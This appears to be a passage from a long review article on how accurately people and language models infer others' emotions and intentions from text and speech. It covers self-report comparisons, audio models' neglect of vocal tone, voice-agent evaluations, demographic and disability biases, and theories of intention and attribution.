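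Six other people then labelled each post from a screenshot. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Five language models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) received the same screenshots and nearly the same instructions. The researchers took a majority vote within each group and compared it with the author's answer.

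Agreement was low for people and models alike, with kappa ranging from 0 to .45 depending on the emotion. It was highest for emotions such as anger, love and sadness, and lowest for realisation, relief and approval. The table gives averages over all the categories, so a rare emotion such as grief counts as much as joy. The last column shows the results after the researchers merged the 28 categories into seven broad groups.

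| Who labelled the post | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | .38 | .50 | .40 | .54 |
| People like the author | .38 | .29 | .32 | .47 |
| Other people | .36 | .24 | .28 | .45 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models outperform human annotators in almost every comparison. The models did score higher on F1, but because of better recall, meaning that they found more of the emotions that the posts' authors had ticked. Their precision was no better than that of people who resembled the author, so when a model labeled a post with an emotion, it was no more likely to be right than such a person.

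Suppose authors ticked an emotion 100 times and these averages held for it. The models would find 50 of the 100 and wrongly see the emotion in about 82 other posts. The people like the author would find 29 and wrongly see it in about 47. Someone searching a large archive for posts that might express grief may prefer the models. For a chatbot that is about to tell someone what a friend feels, precision matters more, and there the models had no advantage. (One table in the paper seems to have swapped the models' median precision and recall. The text puts them at .33 and .67, which fits the averages.)

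The models also tended to give a post more labels than its author did, and they hardly ever marked a post as expressing no emotion. Authors marked about 6% of their posts (some 46) neutral, while the models' combined vote was neutral for 0.1%, or about one post. A system that finds some emotion in nearly everything will miss fewer emotions, but it will also attribute feelings to people who were only passing on information. The models that labelled the French interviews leaned towards neutral, so not all language models have this tendency.

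Voting may explain part of the gap in recall. An emotion counted only if at least two of the three people ticked it, so if each ticked a different emotion, none counted. Individually, the annotators who resembled the author had an average recall of .39, although the paper calculates that average differently. The models agreed with one another more than the people did, so voting discarded a smaller share of their choices. The .40 is also for a panel of five models, while someone who consults a chatbot normally gets an answer from only one.

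### Where readers went wrong

Li and colleagues read the posts on which annotators had done very well or very badly. The posts they did well on had explicit wording. Authors who ticked joy had written "happy", those who ticked gratitude had written "thank you", and those who ticked confusion had asked a direct question. Where the wording was less clear, annotators typically found some of the author's emotions but missed others or added ones the author hadn't ticked.

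The bad failures had several causes. Some posts contained almost no emotional wording. One introduced a pet dove named Toki with a smiley, and its author had ticked love, excitement and optimism. Many others were Reddit replies, and the annotators had not seen what the author was replying to. Some authors also chose "neutral" for posts with plainly emotional language. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that such language need not reflect an inner state. The posts' authors may instead have misread the survey question and reported what they had felt rather than what the post expressed.

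Annotators who resembled the author did slightly better. The difference in F1 between the two groups was statistically significant, but for individual annotators it was only .30 against .28. When the researchers told the models the author's age group, gender and race, the F1 scores changed by more than chance would explain, but the median stayed at .40. That is unsurprising, since millions of people share these traits, which reveal little about how any one of them writes. The study did not test the author's friends, who might have far more relevant information, such as that the author never uses exclamation marks.

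### How much the study proves

The study's biggest limitation is that the people who wrote the posts reported the emotions they expressed, so it cannot show how well anyone recognizes the emotions the writers felt. Felt emotions are probably harder to recognize, because a post can leave them out altogether.

Some of the disagreement is about vocabulary. This scoring counts it as a disagreement when an author ticks "joy" and a reader ticks "excitement", though few people would call the reader mistaken. Merging the categories raised the models' F1 from .40 to .54. A classifier that Demszky and colleagues trained on their own raters' labels also improved, from .46 on the full list to .64 on six emotions. Coarser categories raise any labeller's score, but even with seven groups the models missed about 40% of the authors' emotions, and these misses were not confusions between near-synonyms.

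More than half of the posts included pictures, so this is not purely a study of text, though that may matter less than it seems. Bagdon and colleagues, whose posts all had pictures, trained a small model to predict the emotion that the author said the post expressed. It reached an F1 of .50 from the text alone and .51 from text and picture together, and pairing the posts with random pictures made no real difference. A model given only the pictures scored .30, better than chance, so the pictures contained some information, but they added almost nothing the model could use beyond the text.

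### Do newer models do better?

Li and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, and later models are much more capable in general. The follow-up studies give little reason to think that greater capability has closed the gap, though none repeats the experiment exactly.

Bagdon and colleagues come closest. Three readers judged each post in their test, and the task was easier because it had six main emotions instead of 28 categories. Individual readers scored an F1 of .47 against the author's own label and .57 against one another. Qwen3-VL, a small language model from 2025 that can also process images, scored .49. The researchers' own model, trained on thousands of posts labelled by their authors, scored .51. It clearly beat individual readers but not a majority vote of three.

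When separate methods stall at the same level, the most likely reason is that the posts lack the necessary information. Bagdon and colleagues found evidence for this by comparing authors' and readers' descriptions of the event behind each post. Readers' F1 was .34 in the quarter of posts where the two descriptions differed most and .61 in the quarter where they were most alike. The researchers also trained a model on the authors' descriptions instead of the posts, and its score rose from .51 to .60. The descriptions may have given it an unfair advantage, because authors wrote them after being asked for an event that caused a particular emotion, such as anger. The researchers removed the emotion words, but people asked for something that made them angry will choose an event and describe it to fit that emotion.

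Stronger models have been tested on an easier task. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in a competition based on the diaries of American service workers. The workers answered the question "How are you feeling?" and rated their own valence and activation at the time, which gives first-party labels for felt emotion. GPT-5's estimates correlated .67 with the workers' valence ratings and .55 with their activation ratings, compared with .56 and .30 for a simple baseline program.

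This is the most encouraging result for attribution from text, and the conditions explain much of it. Everyone had just been asked how they felt, and nearly half of the entries were lists of feeling words. Few messages to a partner or a helpdesk are like that. The good result for activation also came largely from workers whose earlier entries and ratings GPT-5 had been given, which provided some evidence of how each of them used words. The researchers' best model for predicting how a worker's mood would change next used only the worker's previous ratings, not the text.

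Customer service is closer to the settings where companies want to use these systems. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), 179 Dutch speakers played customers with a problem and chatted with what they believed was a chatbot. A student was typing the replies, sometimes with instructions to leave the customer dissatisfied. Each participant labelled their own messages from one conversation, and three outside annotators labelled the same 838 messages. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa but allows for several labellers and several labels per message. Alpha was .61 among the annotators and averaged .21 between annotators and customers.

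Annotators often saw gratitude where the customer reported none, presumably because people politely say "thank you" to end a conversation whatever they feel. When customers reported relief, annotators tended to call it gratitude. Annotators also labeled some of the annoyance that customers reported as neutral, so this method could miss unhappy customers. Only the annotators had received training in the categories, so part of the gap may come from differences in how the two groups understood the labels.

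### Is the author right?

All of these comparisons treat the author's answer as correct, but there are good reasons to doubt that it always is. One is that authors may misremember what they felt or meant. Bagdon and colleagues asked people to recall an event and how they had judged it at the time, and warn that recall may have distorted the answers. The oldest tweet in Oprea and Magdy's collection was from 2008, so about eleven years had passed when its author explained the joke.

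People also care how they appear to others, including researchers, so someone who posted an attack on a colleague may tick "disappointment" rather than "anger". Some people answer carelessly. Hryhoryeva and colleagues mention workers who gave the same rating entry after entry. Others can't find the right word. In the customer service experiment, only the customers, never the annotators, used the option "label not found", which suggests that a feeling looks simpler to an observer than to the person who has it.

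Li and colleagues checked the labels that authors gave their own posts and judged that 9.2% had no reasonable justification in the text. They kept these labels. A label that doesn't fit the text may come from an inattentive author or from one who correctly reported something the text didn't convey, and an outsider cannot tell which.

Errors of this kind make readers look less accurate than they are. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the service workers had rated the same state twice and their two ratings correlated .80. If their errors were random, a reader who knew their states perfectly would correlate only √.80, or about .89, with a single rating, and GPT-5's .67 would be about .75 when corrected for those errors. None of these studies asked authors to label the same text twice, so nobody knows how high a perfect reader would have scored.

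Readers who see the same incomplete text fill the gaps in the same way, which probably explains much of their agreement about emotions. Careless authors could also explain why readers agree with one another more than with the author, since this would happen if every reader saw the true emotion and the authors ticked boxes at random. But when Bagdon and colleagues asked what had happened, readers' accounts of the event also resembled one another more than they resembled the author's. An author is unlikely to be wrong about whether the post concerned a funeral or a cancelled flight, so carelessness is unlikely to explain that result.

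*Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) used Reddit posts instead of questionnaires. The researchers collected more than 33,000 posts containing phrases such as "I feel panicked", hid the emotion word, and asked language models to supply it. The posters had chosen their words without a list to pick from or a researcher watching. GPT-4o supplied the exact word 31% of the time, and 36% when it first saw four similar posts with their answers. Exact matching is a strict test, since "grateful" counts as wrong if the poster wrote "thankful". The models also chose milder words, such as "angry" for "furious" and "afraid" for "terrified", and overused "anxious", "overwhelmed" and "frustrated".

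The researchers then took 213 posts where GPT-4o's word implied a different mix of basic emotions from the author's, and showed both words to three emotion experts without saying which was which. A majority of the experts preferred the model's word in 97 cases and the author's in 89. They were unanimous in only 36% of cases. The experts had only the post, so they could judge which word suited the text, but not which was true of the writer. Their preferences therefore don't show that the model understood the writers better than the writers understood themselves. When the experts chose the model's word, it was often because it was more specific or closer to the textbook definition of an emotion. The experiment does show that experts can find a wrong guess as convincing as the right answer, so a plausible reading deserves less trust than it tends to get.

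An author can be mistaken or insincere about her feelings, but she still knows what happened that day and what she left unsaid. If a model calls her post angry and she replies that she was only tired, agreement from four other models adds little, because all five read the same few words.

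## Emotion in the sound of a voice

If the woman had said "Fine. Do whatever you want" in a voice message, her partner could have heard how loudly and quickly she spoke, how long she paused first, and whether her pitch moved or stayed flat. Researchers call these paralinguistic cues, which also include voice quality, such as breathiness or harshness. *The Sound of Emotional Prosody*, a review of nearly three decades of research, describes a study that measured 29 acoustic features in recordings of 14 emotional states. The 16 most useful features were four measures of pitch, one of speech rate, an estimate of loudness, and various measures of voice quality. Different combinations of features predicted which emotion listeners would recognise, so the study was about perceived emotion.

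### Transcribing first, or processing the sound

Many voice systems never use cues such as pitch and pauses. A system called a cascade turns speech into text, passes the text to a language model and reads out the reply in a synthetic voice. Other systems feed the audio itself to the model, so these cues are at least available to it.

*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) points out that a system that transcribes speech first cannot act on a caller's tone, because the transcription discards it. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) found that the transcription program Whisper also dropped 35 of 36 second voices on the line and 11 of 13 background sounds. Some companies that sell speech recognition also report callers' "sentiment", which they compute from the transcript, so a customer who sounds furious but chooses polite words may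 get a favourable score.

### What listeners hear and what speakers report

Programs that process the sound of a voice have mostly learned from listeners' labels of the speaker's emotions. El-Tawil and colleagues tested whether such programs can also predict how speakers rate their own emotions. They trained WavLM on the sound of podcasts alone, and Longformer and ModernBERT on the transcripts. They also gave transcripts to gpt-oss-20B, a general-purpose language model, without training it for the task.

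They then used two collections of recordings rated by both listeners and speakers. MuSE contains 273 unscripted monologues of about two minutes each, and the speakers rated their own valence and activation right after each one. IEMOCAP contains conversations between actors, who later watched the recordings and rated themselves segment by segment.

The researchers measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC:

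$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\,r\,s_x s_y}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (m_x - m_y)^2}$$

Here *x* stands for the model's ratings and *y* for the speaker's, *r* is the ordinary correlation between them, *s* is the standard deviation (how spread out the ratings are) and *m* is the average. A CCC of 1 means the ratings are identical, and 0 means no agreement. An ordinary correlation shows only whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, while the CCC also drops if one set is higher overall or more spread out. Suppose a model's ratings follow the speaker's perfectly, so that *r* is 1, and both standard deviations are 1. If the model rates everything one point too high, the CCC is 2/(1 + 1 + 1), or about .67. If it rates everything three points too high, the CCC is about .18.

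| Comparison | MuSE activation | MuSE valence | IEMOCAP activation | IEMOCAP valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model (WavLM) with listeners | .48 | .42 | .61 | .45 |
| Sound model with speakers | .03 | .26 | .53 | .42 |
| Text model (Longformer) with listeners | .11 | .62 | .34 | .41 |
| Text model with speakers | .08 | .32 | .34 | .39 |
| gpt-oss-20B with speakers | .04 | .34 | .24 | .40 |
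| Listeners with speakers | −.04 | .30 | .56 | .78 |

On MuSE, the sound model's ratings of activation agreed fairly well with listeners' ratings (.48) but hardly at all with the speakers' own (.03). Listeners' ratings matched the speakers' no better (−.04). The model had learned what an excited voice sounds like to other people, which in these recordings was almost unrelated to how excited the speakers said they were.

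Two differences in how speakers and listeners gave their ratings don't explain their disagreement well. They may use the rating scale differently, but that can only shrink a CCC towards zero, and cannot turn a positive relation into a negative one. Speakers also gave one rating for a whole monologue, while listeners rated segments of about 12 seconds. But when El-Tawil and colleagues averaged the listeners' ratings over each monologue, agreement on activation fell further, to −.18.

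Valence was easier, with most models reaching about .3 on MuSE. The result also depended heavily on how much a passage's content mattered to the speaker, which gpt-oss-20B scored from 1 to 5. On MuSE passages with a score of 5, the model's valence estimates agreed with the speakers' own ratings at .8, compared with .49 for a score of 4 and close to 0 for scores of 1 and 2. Within these groups, the text models consistently beat the sound model on self-reported valence. When people talk about something that matters to them, their words seem to be a better guide to whether they feel good or bad than how they sound.

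The .8 needs some caution because a language model assigned the significance scores, and nobody asked the speakers what mattered to them. The researchers checked a random tenth of the scores for obvious errors. The same model also estimated valence, so the top group may partly consist of passages whose wording it could easily interpret. It did not significantly outperform the best Longformer and ModernBERT versions on that group, which suggests that the passages were easy for text models in general. A system that works only on significant passages would also have to identify them first.

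### Acted and natural speech

Two differences could explain why the figures for IEMOCAP were so much higher. Its speakers were actors, who try to make an emotion audible, so more of it reaches a listener. They also rated themselves after watching the recordings, which put them in much the same position as an outside observer. Someone who sees herself shouting may rate her activation as high whatever she felt at the time. El-Tawil and colleagues think the timing of the self-ratings probably explains the closer agreement between speakers and listeners. But the two collections differ in both respects, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributes.

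MuSE is the more relevant test for anyone who wants to know what a caller feels. Skill on acted speech may not carry over to MuSE. After further training on the actors' self-ratings, WavLM's agreement with MuSE speakers on valence fell from .26 to .04.

A much larger study of everyday speech gives a more favourable result for activation, or arousal. Koch, Harari and colleagues (2026), in *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life*, collected 12,285 phone recordings from 934 young adults in the United States, who also rated how content, sad and aroused they felt. The researchers trained models on these self-ratings rather than on listeners' labels, then tested them on people whose recordings were not in the training data. Predictions correlated with self-ratings at .37 for contentment, .35 for arousal and .24 for sadness. Like the similar correlations for faces, these may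 be useful for research on large groups but are little help in judging how one person feels at a particular moment.

Most of that information came from the words. Transcripts alone gave .36 for contentment and .32 for arousal, while standard measures of pitch, loudness and similar features gave .15 and .11. A model that processed the audio directly did about as well as the text model on arousal, probably because it also picked up some of what people said. Words about tiredness and illness predicted low arousal, so some methods can detect arousal, though here it showed mainly in what people said about themselves. Koch and colleagues had asked people to describe their situation, thoughts and feelings, which favoured the words, and different phones and microphone distances may have distorted the sound.

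The sound of a voice may be more useful for comparing the same person at different times, as visible expressions were in the study of tennis players. *Digital Phenotyping of Voice Biomarkers for Psychological States in College Students* found that students' voices changed with their daily mood, and that acoustic features contributed most to distinguishing positive from negative states. But arousal on its own was not reliably associated with the voice.

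### Do language models use tone of voice?

Speech-capable language models can process both words and sound, but they relied mainly on the words in tests by Chen, Guo and colleagues (*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, 2025). The researchers played the models neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", in various emotional tones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the emotion 35% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. On laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, the models scored between 16% and 23%, below the 33% they would have scored by always choosing the most common answer.

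Conflicts between tone and words are a harder test. *When Tone and Words Disagree* (2026) gives the example "Well done—now we're both trapped", spoken angrily, though a careful reader could infer the anger from "now we're both trapped". In *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*, Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025) removed such clues by producing every sentence in four tones, including angry and sad versions of "I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!" They told four models to judge only the tone and ignore the words. The models' answers matched the tone little more often than the 25% expected by chance. When a sentence named an emotion, their answers matched that emotion 80% to 100% of the time.

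The tone was at least partly audible. A simpler program that analysed only the sound got about half of the clips right, and human listeners got between 39% and 62% right, depending on which speech generator produced the clip.

Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, investigated where models lose information about vocal tone. A probe could identify the emotion in the voice about 75% of the time from the part of the model that first processes the audio, but only 59% to 67% of the time from the last layer. Between those two points, it became easier to extract whether the words were positive or negative. The researchers then trained three open models on artificial speech in which tone and words often conflicted, and the models' accuracy on tone rose from about 40% to between 75% and 78%. On recordings from other sources, two models improved by only one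 to six percentage points and the third got worse, so much of the gain was probably specific to the training material.

Newer models make better use of the audio, but not for every kind of speech. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) reports that adding the sound to the transcript raised the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 from 81% to 91% on scripted emotional sentences. With the same instructions, it lowered accuracy from 61% to 54% on dialogue from the television series *Friends*. Each standard deviation of mismatch between tone and words raised the OpenAI model's odds of error by 15% to 25%, including in unscripted speech. Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio also made more errors on mismatched scripted sentences, but on the television dialogue and the unscripted speech the effect was clear only for OpenAI's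 model.

### Hearing a tone and acting on it

A system may also fail to act on a tone it can identify. Bartelds and colleagues gave four live voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba the role of a call-taker. In one scenario, a frightened caller authorised a bank transfer of $8,400, and the systems approved it in 19 of 20 runs. In another, a caller agreed to volunteer in a mocking voice, and the systems signed the caller up every time. When the researchers asked directly whether the speaker sounded frightened or sarcastic, three of the four systems usually answered correctly.

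Instructions helped in some cases. When the researchers told the systems not to act on the words alone if the voice signalled fear or pressure, the systems referred 15 of 20 transfers requested in a frightened voice to staff and still approved 16 of 20 requested in a calm one. A similar instruction made almost no difference when a crying caller insisted to an emergency dispatcher that nothing was wrong, and the systems ended that call in 19 of 20 runs.

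Models that fail in this way can still rank highly on other tests. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and GPT-Realtime-2 both enrolled every sarcastic volunteer, but *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) ranks Gemini 3.1 Flash Live first, and GPT-Realtime-2 just behind it, at recognising when tone changes the meaning of an apparent yes.

Mangla's test is broader, with 28 systems and 183 scenarios in which the words stay the same but the sound changes the right action. Of the 23 systems that could also work from a transcript, 11 responded to the audio more than a pipeline that transcribed the speech first. When the sound made a protective step the right action, the 28 systems carried out the routine request 41% of the time, compared with 58% for the pipeline. Poor hearing was a small part of the problem for the four leading systems. Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would have raised their average score by .04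 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that perfect decisions would have raised it by .28.

When these four identified panic or gasping, they followed the words in only 6% of calls, compared with 52% for quieter states such as confusion and resignation. Following the words is not always a mistake, since a resigned customer may still want the payment to go through, and Mangla accepts that readers may dispute some of the "right" answers. Some of the cues may also have been hard for anyone to hear, because most of the clips had been approved by an AI judge that agreed with people on only a third of the 61 clips used to check it.

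Nearly all of the voices in these two studies were synthetic and had no felt emotion for the systems to identify. The tests measure whether a system notices and uses expressed emotion. A system could pass all of them and still be wrong about how excited the MuSE speakers felt.

### Accent, language, age and disability

People can recognise some emotions in languages they don't speak. *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis* reports that listeners identified about 60% of posed vocal emotions, compared with 20% expected from guessing. But familiarity with a language helps. *Algorithmic voice transformations reveal the phonological basis of language-familiarity effects* used software to make the same acoustic changes to French and Japanese speech. French and Japanese listeners each recognised the resulting emotions better in their own language, so the advantage cannot come only from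 different customs of expression. *Speak or shout?* found this advantage in Chinese listeners, though not in a group of Arabic speakers.

Listeners supply most of the emotion labels used to train models on speech. A model trained on labels from listeners who are unfamiliar with a way of speaking will learn their mistakes too.

The direct evidence on machines is mixed. Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025), in *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, asked 12 Danish teenagers and 12 adults aged 55 to 82 to say one neutral sentence in four emotional tones, in Danish and in English. They chose the older group because AI datasets contain too few older adults. A model trained on English podcasts showed no significant difference between the age groups or the languages. This result is mildly reassuring, but groups of 12 can reveal only large differences, and the participants acted out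 the emotions on request.

Systems may also use the words to judge who is speaking. Bartelds and colleagues had older-sounding voices read lines written for a young child. GPT Realtime 2 gave a child's age in all 40 runs, while human listeners' median estimates ranged from 40 to 85. When speakers with five different accents read passages about Italy, Japan or the Netherlands, the same system mostly named the country in the passage and described features of an accent the speaker did not have. Such a system could likewise describe an emotional tone it inferred from the script.

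*CO-VADA* (2025) summarises earlier findings that speech systems perform worse for some accents, for children and older people, and for people with dysarthria, a disorder affecting control of the speech muscles. Many of these findings concern transcription, but transcription errors can lead to wrong emotion labels. Even a perfect transcript preserves dialect, and in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) a popular text classifier's rate of false "anger" labels was 25% on General American English tweets and 60% on tweets in African American Vernacular English.

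Some disabilities change the cues that these systems measure. According to *(Dys)Prosody in Parkinson's Disease*, 70% to 90% of people with Parkinson's develop a speech disorder marked by flat pitch, flat loudness and misplaced pauses. A model could easily mistake this speech for sadness or boredom. Human listeners also have trouble in some studies. *The Dysarthric Expressed Emotional Database (DEED)* cites one in which they struggled to recognise most emotions in English speakers with Parkinson's, but also a Dutch one that found no significant difference between speakers with and without dysarthria.

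A listener cannot tell from a diagnosis alone how someone will sound. In *How neurotypical listeners recognize emotions expressed through vocal cues*, non-autistic listeners accurately recognised the emotions autistic women intended to express, except fear, but had more difficulty with those of autistic men.

*DementiaBank-Emotion* (2026) found emotional expression in 16.9% of the speech of people with Alzheimer's disease, compared with 5.7% for healthy speakers. The people with Alzheimer's often laughed to save face when they had trouble finding words. A classifier that had learned from healthy speakers to label laughter as joy would mislabel those moments.

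## Intention: what a speaker means and what a speaker plans

When the woman in the dinner example texts "Fine. Do whatever you want", she is trying to get her partner to understand something. She may also be trying to keep him away from the football. To explain her message, a chatbot has to work out what she wants him to understand, but it often doesn't have to decide whether she also plans to keep him from going.

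### Being understood, and everything beyond it

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of what it is to mean something in his article *Meaning* (1957). A speaker intends the hearer to respond in some way, usually by believing something, and intends the hearer to do so because they recognise this intention. Grice contrasts this with Herod presenting Salome with the head of John the Baptist. Herod no doubt wanted her to know that John was dead, but the head would have shown her that even if he hadn't intended it to. Someone who tells her "John is dead" relies on her recognising what they intend her to believe.

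A communicative intention is what a speaker wants the hearer to understand by an utterance. The woman presumably wants her partner to understand that he may go to the match. She may also want him to notice that she is unhappy about it, in which case her displeasure is part of what she means, even though the message doesn't state it. But suppose she secretly hopes the message will make him feel guilty enough to stay. His guilt is then an effect she plans rather than part of what she means, because a communicative intention succeeds only if the hearer recognises it, and her plan works best if he never notices it.

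A further intention is anything a person plans to do or bring about beyond being understood. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man moving his arm up and down to work a pump. He is pumping contaminated water to fill a house's tank, and filling the tank to poison the people inside. Each answer to the question "why are you doing that?" gives a further intention. A neighbour can see that he is pumping water, and can understand him if he says so, without suspecting the poison. In the same way, the partner can understand "Do whatever you want" and act on it without knowing whether the woman would like an evening alone or plans to bring up the grievance later.

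The boundary between what she means and what she plans depends on what she wants him to recognise. Suppose she says "Fine" to ask him to come to the dinner, and expects him to hear it as a request. If he takes it as permission, he has misunderstood her.

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) explains why a further intention is also more than a wish. She can wish that he would come to the dinner and also wish that he could see the match, but she can't sensibly plan on both. People who intend something look for ways to do it and rule out options that would get in the way. If she intends to get him to the dinner, she will probably take other steps, such as telling her sister to expect two guests. A chatbot given one pasted text has almost none of this evidence from her conduct over time.

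Claims about motive and character go further still. A motive is why a speaker wants what she is aiming at. Anscombe points out that some motives, such as revenge and gratitude, concern something that has already happened. Character covers how the speaker behaves in general.

| Claim about the message | What it attributes | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| "She's saying you can go, and that she isn't pleased" | Communicative intention | The wording, the exchange before it, how the couple usually text |
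| "She wants you to back down" | Further intention | Her own account of her aim, what she does next |
| "She's punishing you for last weekend" | Motive | What happened last weekend, and whether it still bothers her |
| "She's manipulative" | Character | Her conduct on many occasions, with other people too |

Each step in inferring a motive from a text adds uncertainty. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot reads a woman's message to a man and is 90% sure what she means. If that reading is right, the chatbot gives a 50% chance that she wants him to back down, and if she does, a 40% chance that she is punishing him. The chance that all three inferences are right is then .9 × .5 × .4, or 18%. A fluent paragraph can make the whole explanation sound as certain as the reading of the message.

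### How people explain one another

Attribution theory is the psychological study of how people explain behaviour in everyday life. Fritz Heider, who founded it with *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958), proposed that people look for the causes of behaviour either in the person or in the situation, and that they treat intended results very differently from accidents. Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe later asked people what makes an action intentional. They concluded in *The Folk Concept of Intentionality* (1997) that people look for a desire for the outcome, a belief that the action will lead to it, an intention to act, awareness of what one is doing, and the skill to do it.

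Malle went on to argue that people explain intentional acts by the person's reasons and unintentional ones by causes. "She wrote that because she wanted you to feel bad" gives a reason, while "she wrote that because she was exhausted" gives a cause. Anyone who gives either explanation has already judged whether the coldness was deliberate.

People make two well-documented errors here. One, which psychologists call correspondence bias, is to give too much weight to a person's disposition and too little to the situation. In a 1967 experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, American students read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimated the writers' real attitudes on a scale from 10 to 70. When the students believed that the writers had chosen their side, they put the pro-Castro writers at about 60 and the anti-Castro writers at about 17. When they knew that someone else had assigned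 the side, their estimates were still about 44 and 23, so they continued to treat the essays as evidence of what the writers believed. Some of that gap may be reasonable, since a person who argues an assigned case well might happen to agree with it.

In *On Cognitive Busyness* (1988), Daniel Gilbert, Brett Pelham and Douglas Krull proposed that people infer a trait first, almost automatically, and then correct for the situation if they have attention to spare. Participants watched a silent film of a fidgeting woman, with subtitles giving the topics she was discussing. When the topics were embarrassing, most viewers made allowances for this. Viewers who also had to memorise the topics made much less allowance, even though they were rehearsing the information that explained her nerves.

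Hostile attribution bias is a tendency to see ill will in ambiguous acts. Kenneth Dodge (1980) told boys that another boy had knocked over the puzzle they were working on. When the other boy's intent was unclear, boys with a reputation for aggression tended to react as though he had done it on purpose. A 2002 meta-analysis by Bram Orobio de Castro and colleagues pooled 41 studies of aggression and hostile attribution in children and found a real but small link between the two, with an average correlation of .17.

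The person asking can introduce both errors into a chatbot's answer. A man who sees hostility in his partner's texts will probably describe their quarrel in a way that makes the partner seem hostile. The chatbot may also have its own tendency to explain behaviour by character, because people constantly do this in the text it learned from.

### Does the model answer the request or the phrasing?

People can phrase one request in many ways, and they want an answer to the request. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, built a measure on this idea. A model that understands what users want should change its answers when their purpose changes and keep them the same when only the wording does. For questions with numerical answers, they split the variance of the answers into three parts:

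$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_I\big(E[v \mid I]\big)}_{\text{purpose}} + \underbrace{E_I\big[\mathrm{Var}_{p \mid I}(E[v \mid p])\big]}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(v \mid p)\big]}_{\text{remainder}}$$

Here *v* is the answer, *I* is the user's purpose and *p* is the exact prompt. The purpose part measures how much average answers differ between purposes. The wording part measures how much average answers differ between phrasings of the same purpose. The remainder measures how much answers vary when the model gets the same prompt again. Dividing each part by the total gives shares that add up to 1.

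As an invented example, suppose someone asks a model many times how many minutes people usually wait for a bus, or for a doctor, and phrases each question in two ways. The average answers are:

| | Wording A | Wording B | Both wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 7 | 13 | 10 |
| Doctor | 27 | 33 | 30 |

The overall average is 20. The averages for bus and doctor are each 10 away from it, so the purpose part is 10², or 100. Each wording is 3 away from the average for its purpose, so the wording part is 3², or 9. If repeated answers to an identical prompt have a standard deviation of 4, the remainder is 4², or 16. The total is 125, of which purpose accounts for 80%, wording for about 7% and the remainder for about 13%.

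Kunievsky and Evans had GPT-4.1 write estimation questions about transport, personal finance, health, logistics and social planning, with 12 purposes for each question. They paraphrased each question by having the model translate it through a chain of languages and back into English. Two people checked 200 of the paraphrases. One judged that 95% kept the original intent, and the other judged that 91% did. Five open models then gave about 1.77 million answers.

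In the two smaller models, LLaMA 3B and 8B, differences in purpose accounted for only about 20% of the variation, and most of the rest was remainder. In LLaMA 70B and in Gemma 12B and 27B, the figure was around 50%. Individual questions varied widely:

| Model and question | Purpose | Wording | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B, bicycles crossing a bridge at different times | .03 | .04 | .93 |
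| LLaMA 70B, waiting times for different services | .76 | .14 | .09 |
| Gemma 27B, hours a city department spends on tasks | .16 | .69 | .14 |

In the last case, some phrasings of a question about event coordination produced answers near 40 hours a month, and others above 100. The larger models were more sensitive than the smaller ones to purpose, but also to wording. In a separate test on loan applications, rewording the bank's instructions shifted LLaMA 70B's decisions about the same applicant. Kunievsky and Evans note that this matters for fairness because people's phrasing varies with dialect and education.

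The five models are well behind the current best, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's chatbots. A more lasting limitation is that "intent" here means what the user wants the model to say. A question about a coin toss and one about the sign of a random number count as having the same intent if each calls for a 1 half the time and a 0 otherwise. This is a narrow kind of communicative intention. A landlord and a burglar who both ask how long a family is usually away in August would also have the same intent, despite their different plans. The measure also rewards consistency rather than correctness, so a model that took every curt reply for anger, however the user phrased the question, would not lose points.

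### Hidden beliefs and hidden roles

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what other people believe, want and intend. Psychologists often test it in children with stories about false beliefs. In one such story, a person finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the child has to say what the person thinks is inside.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Michal Kosinski (2024) gave models 40 such tasks. Each had eight versions, including some where the person's belief was true, and a model had to get all eight right to pass. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Tomer Ullman (2023) had already shown that a small change to a task could make an earlier model, GPT-3.5, fail it. When he made the bag transparent, so the popcorn was visible, the model still answered that the person believed it held chocolate.

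In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), James Strachan and colleagues used a wider set of tests and compared the models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat people at understanding hints, false beliefs and misdirection. It did badly on stories about faux pas, such as one in which a visitor calls a friend's newly bought curtains horrible. Asked whether the visitor knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to answer that the story did not give enough information. When the researchers asked which was more likely, it answered correctly. Its caution had been scored as a failure to understand, though such caution would often be right when judging a real person's state of mind.

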